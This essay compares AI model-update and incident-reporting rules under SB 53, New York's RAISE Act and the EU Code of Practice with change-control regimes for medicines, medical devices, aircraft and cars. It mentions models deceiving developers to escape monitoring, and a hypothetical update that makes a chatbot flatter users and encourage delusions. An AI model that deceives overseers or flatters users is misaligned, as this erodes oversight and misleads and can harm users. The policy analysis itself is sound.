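The framework has a bigger gap under California's SB 53, which requires it to explain how OpenAI decides when a model has been "substantially modified" and so needs a new report. That phrase does not appear in the framework. OpenAI limits its rule on updating reports to models subject to the EU AI Act. Separately, it says it "may from time to time" conduct lighter tests, and gives the release of an updated model as a possible occasion for them.

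OpenAI could argue that its European rule also covers California, since it uses one document for both reports and its main models are available in both places. But readers cannot tell from the framework which updates OpenAI thinks require a new report in California. The attorney general or a court would have to decide whether that satisfies the law.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

A faulty update can also create a duty after release, if it leads to a sufficiently serious incident.

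| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's new office |
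| Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| Code of Practice | A death | 10 days | The same |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

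New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents may differ less from California's law than it appears to. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, singles out the deadline as a marked departure. But in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul said the 72 hours would start when the developer determined that a critical safety incident had occurred. In California, the period starts at discovery, so a developer that investigated for two weeks before making that determination could report later in New York than in California.

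The definitions matter more than the deadlines. California's "critical safety incident" covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

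A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. In Europe, a provider must report a single death, even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was a cause.

Under OpenAI's framework, reports of possible safety incidents can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether the event is a safety incident and how severe it is, investigate the cause, and then check whether any law requires the company to report it.

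### A hypothetical flattering update

Suppose that in 2027 a large developer that has signed the Code releases an update like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The model is big enough for all these laws to apply. A change in post-training makes it flatter users more but gives it no new dangerous capability. Like OpenAI in 2025, the developer has not tested for flattery.

| Rules | Would the developer have to publish anything? | Would it have to tell a regulator? | What is unsettled |
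|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | No | Whether the update is a substantial modification |
| California's training-data law | Possibly, about the data | No | Whether the update is a substantial modification of the system |
| RAISE Act | Probably not | No | The same as under SB 53, unless the new office makes a rule |
| AI Act | Possibly a revised summary of training content | It would have to update its documentation and provide it on request | When the summary must change |
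| Code of Practice | Probably not | Only if flattery undermined its case for accepting the risks | Whether flattery can be a systemic risk |

In California, whether the update counts as a substantial modification depends on the developer's own framework. Even if it did, the report would not have to mention flattery. The developer would list languages and intended uses, summarise its tests for catastrophic risk, and could truthfully say that nothing had got worse. New York's law would probably produce the same result.

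The Code is more open to interpretation, and could plausibly cover a chatbot that encourages the delusions of even a small share of several hundred million users. One of its four specified systemic risks is "harmful manipulation", which includes distorting the beliefs of large populations through persuasion or deception. Providers must also consider risks to public mental health, and their list of possible sources of risk includes a model's misalignment with human intent.

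The case against treating flattery as a systemic risk under the Code seems stronger. The Code describes manipulation as "strategic", but a model that flatters people because training rewarded approval may have no strategy. A systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models flatter people too. OpenAI reads the manipulation category narrowly. The examples in its framework are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand.

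Even if flattery did count, the developer would probably have missed the deadline without knowing it. A deliberate change that undermines the risk assessment requires a new report before release. The developer changed the post-training deliberately, but it had no test for flattery, so it had no reason to think the change affected the assessment until users complained. It would then have had a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report. In 2025 the developer withdrew its model update within days, so the faulty version might have been gone before the AI Office received anything.

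The six-month update might still cover the change, because a greater tendency to flatter is a change in propensities. A developer that used OpenAI's wording could skip the update by arguing that capabilities had not materially changed.

If someone died after the model had encouraged a delusion, however, a European provider that suspected a link would have ten days to report the death to the AI Office, which would learn about the update from the report. Under California's SB 53, a single death would not count as a catastrophe. A lawyer might call the incident a loss of control, which the law does not define, but a model that does what its training rewarded is not an obvious example.

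None of these rules would clearly require the developer to tell users that the model had become more flattering. A release note with as little detail as OpenAI's of 25 April 2025 would probably comply with all of them.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request information, access models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are a much stronger deterrent than California's maximum fine of $1 million.

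Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission regards later post-training as part of the same model, so a provider could argue that the extra time also covers new updates to an old model. On that reading, if OpenAI had kept GPT-4o, which it released in 2024, in service, it could have updated the model in early 2027 without the new documentation.

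The Next Web reports that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face breach and that 15 US states have demanded the preservation of evidence. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI and asked for records on sycophancy, a topic more closely related to product updates.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the incident-reporting duties work, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. Readers may learn how many incidents the office reviewed, but not which models or updates were involved.

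## Change disclosure for medicines, medical devices, aircraft and cars

AI laws mostly let developers decide which changes matter. Makers of medicines, medical devices, aircraft and cars follow older, stricter rules on changes. Abraham and Bucknall cite the first three industries as evidence that such rules can coexist with fast-moving technology, though they do not claim that AI poses the same risks. In all four industries, the company usually judges first how important a change is, but a regulator can overrule it or inspect the records behind its decision.

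### Medicines

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it also approves the drug's ingredients, manufacturing process, quality tests and label. A company that later changes any of these must tell the agency. FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004) gave the rules on such changes, 21 CFR 314.70, much of their present form. It carried out a 1997 law and requires manufacturers to assess the effects of manufacturing changes.

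The current US regulation, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR), classifies changes to an approved drug by how likely they are to harm the drug's "identity, strength, quality, purity, or potency" in ways that could affect its safety or effectiveness.

| Class | Potential for harm | Example | When the company can sell the changed drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Substantial | A new sterilisation method | After the FDA approves the change |
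| Moderate | Moderate | Some packaging changes that do not affect the drug's quality | 30 days after the FDA receives notice, unless it objects |
| Moderate, with immediate effect | A category the FDA has designated | Many additions to the label's warnings | As soon as the FDA receives notice |
| Minor | Minimal | Removing an ingredient that only affects colour | Immediately, with details in the next annual report |

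The company chooses the class of a change, but the FDA can correct it. If the agency decides within the 30 days that a "moderate" change is a major one, the company has to wait for approval. If the FDA later rejects a change, it can order the company to stop selling the changed drug.

Every class of change requires evidence, and even for a minor one the drug company must give the FDA a full description, the date of the change and the data from its tests. OpenAI gave no test figures in its release notes for any of the nine ChatGPT updates counted earlier. The comparison is not quite fair, because a drug company sends its data to a regulator and OpenAI was writing for the public, though OpenAI had no regulator to send such data to.

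The immediate category, which lets companies warn people quickly, was central to the US Supreme Court case *Wyeth v. Levine*. Diana Levine lost an arm to gangrene after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. Wyeth argued that it could not have strengthened the warning because the FDA had approved the label. In 2009 the court rejected this argument, partly because Wyeth could have added a stronger warning without waiting for approval. Wyeth therefore remained responsible for keeping the label adequate, despite the FDA's approval.

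The public learns much less about changes to a drug than the FDA does. A modern prescription label carries its revision date and, near the top, a list of recent major changes to important sections, such as dosage and warnings. The FDA also publishes the labels and approval histories of approved drugs in an online database. Annual reports and manufacturing details, such as the replacement of a factory machine, mostly stay confidential.

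### Software changes in medical devices

Many medical devices reach the US market through a submission called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer needs a new clearance if it makes a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives manufacturers a series of questions to work through:

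1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? If so, the manufacturer probably needs no new clearance.
2. Does it only return the device to the specifications the FDA last cleared? Again, probably no new clearance.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the device does not already control, or require a new safeguard against such harm? If so, the manufacturer probably needs clearance.
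4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its medical job? If so, the manufacturer probably needs clearance.

If none of the answers indicates that a new submission is needed, the manufacturer records its reasoning and makes the change. An FDA investigator can ask to see the record. The questions apply whether the company calls the change a patch, a bug fix or a "tweak". Significant improvements need clearance, as significant deteriorations do.

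The manufacturer must compare the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, rather than the previous version, so several small updates can together require a submission even if none would alone. Anthropic's rules on retesting need the same safeguard.

Under the guidance, a company also has to submit a change if its risk assessment finds that the change could significantly affect safety, even when routine tests turn up nothing unexpected. If the company expects no significant effect but the tests produce unexpected results, it has to reconsider. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI gave good test results more weight than its expert testers' concerns about GPT-4o.

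### Approving an AI device's updates in advance

A manufacturer that retrains an AI device several times a year could spend much of its time waiting for clearance. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without filing a new submission for each one.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. A hypothetical plan might cover software that checks photographs of skin for signs of cancer.

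- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The company might plan to retrain the software so that it works with photographs from more kinds of camera.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It includes a pass mark, such as finding at least 92% of cancers. The test photographs must be ones the software has never seen, generally from several clinics that did not supply the training photographs.
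- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks. Retraining might improve the average result but make the software worse on darker skin, so the company would explain how its tests would detect that.

The company can release the retrained software under the plan if it finds 94% of cancers and passes the other tests, but not if it finds only 90%. A manufacturer that departed from its plan would generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA could seize the device or go to court.

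The FDA recommends that a plan cover only a few specific changes that the company can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The agency will also consider plans for devices that update automatically, but it suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go.

The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the standards an update must meet and how users will learn about it. The label should say that the device uses machine learning and has an approved plan. After an update, it should also describe what changed and how well the device now performs. Companies can leave out trade secrets. Each plan has a title and version number, which the FDA cites in its authorisation letter so that readers can tell which plan it approved.

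FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeping the same three parts. According to a legal summary by Brown and Szewczyk (2025), it also explains when a change still requires a new submission. Most of the advice is not binding, although the law that provides for the plans is.

### Reporting a correction to a device

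A manufacturer may also need to fix a device that is already in use. eCFR's *General Provisions* defines a correction to include modifying, adjusting or relabelling a device without taking it away. If the manufacturer makes the correction to reduce a risk to health, eCFR's *Reports and Records* requires a report to the FDA within ten working days of starting the correction.

The report must describe what went wrong and what the company is doing about it. It must also list any injuries, the number of devices involved and the customers who received them, and include copies of what the company told those customers. The public can obtain the report after the FDA removes trade secrets and private information. Filing it does not count as an admission that the device hurt anyone, which gives companies one less reason not to file.

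A company does not have to report a change that only improves performance. For any correction it does not report, it must write down why, have a designated person review the decision, and keep the record for two years beyond the device's expected life.

The FDA enforces the duty to report corrections. Christopher Devine, a consultant to device companies, quotes an FDA warning letter to a maker of remote patient monitors. A customer had complained in June 2015 that a monitor had locked up. The FDA cited the case as an example of the company's failure to report a correction meant to reduce a health risk, and said this failure made the devices misbranded.

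In September 2025, Anthropic wrote on its status page that a fault had affected "a small percentage" of requests. A device manufacturer would have had to give the FDA a number, but Anthropic faced no such requirement.

### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of each type of aircraft in the United States. Under 14 CFR 21.93, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. A manufacturer can make minor changes through a procedure the FAA accepts, but must show that a major change meets the safety rules. The FAA delegates much of this checking to authorised employees of the manufacturer.

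Aircraft manufacturers send airlines service bulletins, which recommend inspections or repairs for aircraft already in use. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. Airlines must comply with a directive, and anyone can read it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

Despite these rules, Boeing disclosed a software change to the 737 MAX badly. The aircraft had a new program called MCAS, which could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move part of the tail each time it activated from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Dominic Gates reported in the *Seattle Times* in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had sent to the FAA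 still contained the lower figure.

The FAA also had to decide how much training pilots would need to move from older 737s. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group making that decision. The pilots had not told the group that MCAS had been extended to lower speeds. MCAS did not appear in the group's published report on training or in US airlines' manuals and training materials. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

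On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed and killed 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that told pilots how to respond but did not name MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines a few days later. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft until November 2020, when it published a directive that required new flight-control software and other changes.

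Boeing's safety analysis described a different version of MCAS from the one passengers flew with. Congress responded to the crashes with a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can control an aircraft without a pilot's command, including how those systems can fail. An AI developer can make the same mistake as Boeing without deceiving anyone if it adjusts a model after testing it and its system card does not say which results came from which version.

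### Car recalls by software update

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they don't need government approval before they sell a new model or change its software. Their main disclosure duty begins when they find a safety defect. They then have five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and they must normally write to owners within 60 days of that report. NHTSA publishes the reports in a searchable database.

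A company still has these duties if it can fix the defect over the internet. In September 2021, Tesla sent its cars an update that helped their driver-assistance system detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, but it did not file a recall. NHTSA, which was investigating crashes into parked emergency vehicles, wrote to Tesla the next month to ask why. The agency explained that a company that fixes a safety defect with an update must also file a recall notice.

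On 12 December 2023, after a two-year NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled just over two million cars because Autosteer, part of its Autopilot system, might not do enough to stop drivers from misusing it. The fix was a software update with stronger warnings and extra checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall. The recall letter was a poor warning because many cars received the new software before their owners received the letter. But the public report recorded the defect, the cars affected and Tesla's proposed fix.

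That record allowed NHTSA to check the fix. In April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because it knew of crashes in cars that had received the update. It also objected that drivers had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it.

### A software number tied to approval

Europe, Japan and other places use a different system, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before companies can sell it. Under UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021, a manufacturer must also show that it can manage software updates safely.

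The regulation links a car's software to its approval through an identifier called an RXSWIN. Each RXSWIN covers the software relevant to one UN regulation, so the software covered by a car's steering approval, for example, can have its own. If a manufacturer changes that software in a way that requires an extended or new approval, it must also change the RXSWIN. An inspector can read the RXSWIN from the car through a standard connection. The manufacturer keeps records that link it to exact software versions, with data for checking that nobody has altered the files.

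Authorities, but not drivers, see most of those records. But the manufacturer must be able to tell the driver about an update before installing it, including its purpose and any functions that will be unavailable during installation.

Under Regulation 156, the detailed records change with every software edit, but the software identification number (RXSWIN) changes only when an edit affects the approval. Hashing a whole chatbot, by contrast, produces a new code even after a spelling correction. An AI company could instead give each model a number like the RXSWIN, which would stay the same only while the model's published safety results still applied.

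### What AI developers could borrow

Several parts of these systems would be useful even without a government agency that approves each model.

| Rule | Possible AI version | Case it might have improved | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of change, from medicines and aircraft | Approval or notice for risky changes, a dated log for small ones | OpenAI's undisclosed cuts to ChatGPT's thinking time in January 2026 | Somebody has to check the company's classification |
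| Advance plans, from medical devices | Tests and pass marks that the company fixes before it trains an update | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Training can change behaviour the plan does not cover |
| Version numbers tied to approval, from cars | An identifier that links the model in use to its safety results | The missing link between GPT-5's system card and its API snapshot | Users cannot inspect the company's servers |
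| Public databases of defects, from cars and aircraft | One searchable list of faults, corrections and rollbacks | The error in a biological weapons test that Anthropic corrected only in a later model's addendum | Companies have to agree on what counts as a defect |

The advance plan is the most promising of these because it would make developers decide how to weigh test results before seeing them. In April 2025, OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts against good user ratings only after seeing the results.

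A developer planning a friendlier version of a chatbot might commit to changing only tone and length, with no meaningful rise in flattery or in poor answers to people in distress. It could also commit to investigating any expert tester's objection, whatever the A/B test showed. With such a plan, OpenAI could still have chosen the wrong tests, but it would have had to explain why it was breaking its own rule instead of deciding afterwards which evidence mattered more.

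In *Safe before sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop recommended oversight modelled on the FDA, with approval at set points before release and continued checks afterwards. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), however, Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued that simply copying drug approval would suit advanced AI badly, partly because regulators would struggle to define the product and the possible harms are so uncertain. Their argument is mainly about approval, so it applies less to a duty to record changes and report corrections. US carmakers have such a duty without needing approval before sale.

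### Models without a single intended use

The FDA can ask whether a skin-cancer program still finds cancer after an update. People use ChatGPT for coding, homework, medical questions and company, so no single test can show that an update is safe for all those uses. A plan that requires updates to stay within a product's intended use would hardly limit them if the product is meant for almost anything.

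Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that safety depends heavily on context. A model asked to write a marketing email, for instance, may have no information showing that the sender will use it for fraud. They have also opposed licensing AI developers, which they consider neither feasible nor effective.

No approval could certify a general model as safe for everything, but a rule on changes would only require checking whether the new version behaves differently from the old one, which is easier. Doctors in the United States can legally prescribe an approved drug for purposes the FDA never assessed, and the manufacturer must still report changes to the drug. The drug rules focus on whether the product has kept its identity, strength and purity. An AI regulator could likewise require comparisons on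 a limited number of important uses, such as answers about self-harm, without claiming to have covered every use.

### Frequent updates

AI companies update their products more often than drug companies change a formula, and they might reasonably worry that a 30-day wait would leave users with a faulty model or one older than a competitor's.

The 12 updates to existing ChatGPT models counted earlier from OpenAI's release notes come to fewer than one a month, which suggests the problem is smaller than it sounds. That count leaves out new models and anything OpenAI did not disclose, and a large developer makes many more changes to prompts, classifiers and servers. But the older systems have different rules for different kinds of change. A company can make a minor drug change immediately and report it later, and a device manufacturer with an approved plan can make the updates it covers without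 waiting for further approval.

The rules for these products also allow fast fixes. A manufacturer usually needs no new clearance to return a device to its last cleared specification. A similar rule for AI would not have delayed OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o if regulators or testers had already accepted the earlier version. However, that version was also somewhat sycophantic, so restoring it did not fully remove the problem.

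A stronger objection is that classifying hundreds of small changes would be expensive. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers for disclosure but expect developers to resist them, because the triggers would expose companies to more audits and reduce their flexibility. Companies could probably afford to keep a written record of each change, since they already need to know what they changed in order to undo it, but they could not afford expert safety tests for each one.

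### Testing whether two versions are equivalent

Drug regulators have an accepted way to compare two versions of a pill, but there is no agreed equivalent for chatbots. In a typical study, volunteers take both versions, and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood. The FDA normally accepts the two as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the averages lies entirely between 80% and 125%.

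AI developers could still copy the logic of the test. An ordinary comparison looks for a difference, and a company that tests too few conversations may simply fail to find one. An equivalence test requires the company to show that any difference is smaller than a limit it set in advance. Suppose the old model flatters users in 5% of test conversations and the new one in 5.5%, and the limit is a change of two percentage points in either direction. (These figures are invented.) The 90% confidence interval for the change is roughly

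(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates and n is the number of conversations with each model. With 200 conversations each, the interval runs from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 4.2, so the company has not shown equivalence. With 2,000, it runs from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 1.7, and the new model passes.

If a company had to run an equivalence test, a small sample would make it harder to pass. OpenAI gave no sample size for its online tests of GPT-5.6, but with an equivalence test it would have had to state how large an increase in undesirable answers the results could rule out.

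Choosing what to measure is the harder problem. The amount of a drug in the blood is a good guide to its effect, but no single number is as good a guide to how a language model behaves. An updated model might pass every test its developer chose while some other behaviour got worse. An equivalence test on the measures OpenAI used in April 2025 would have missed the sycophancy.

In 2017 the German company Merck changed the inactive ingredients of Levothyrox, a thyroid medicine that about three million people in France were taking, after the French regulator asked for a more stable product. The new version had passed an equivalence test on healthy volunteers, but thousands of patients reported side effects. Researchers disagreed over whether an average result could show that individual patients could switch safely. In 2020 a French appeal court ordered Merck to pay €1,000 each to more than 3,000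 patients because it had not informed them clearly enough about the new formula. Even when an industry agrees on an equivalence test, passing it does not remove the need to tell users clearly about a change.

### Who would check

All these rules depend on someone being able to check a company's statements against the product. Drug inspectors can visit a factory, and NHTSA can buy a car and drive it. The FAA had legal access to Boeing's engineers but still approved training for the 737 MAX without knowing how MCAS worked, partly because it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing.

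An AI regulator would be in a weaker position if it could only use the public version of a chatbot, because it could test the answers but not see what the company had changed. It would need access to the company's internal records and the old version of the model, and enough technical staff to understand both.
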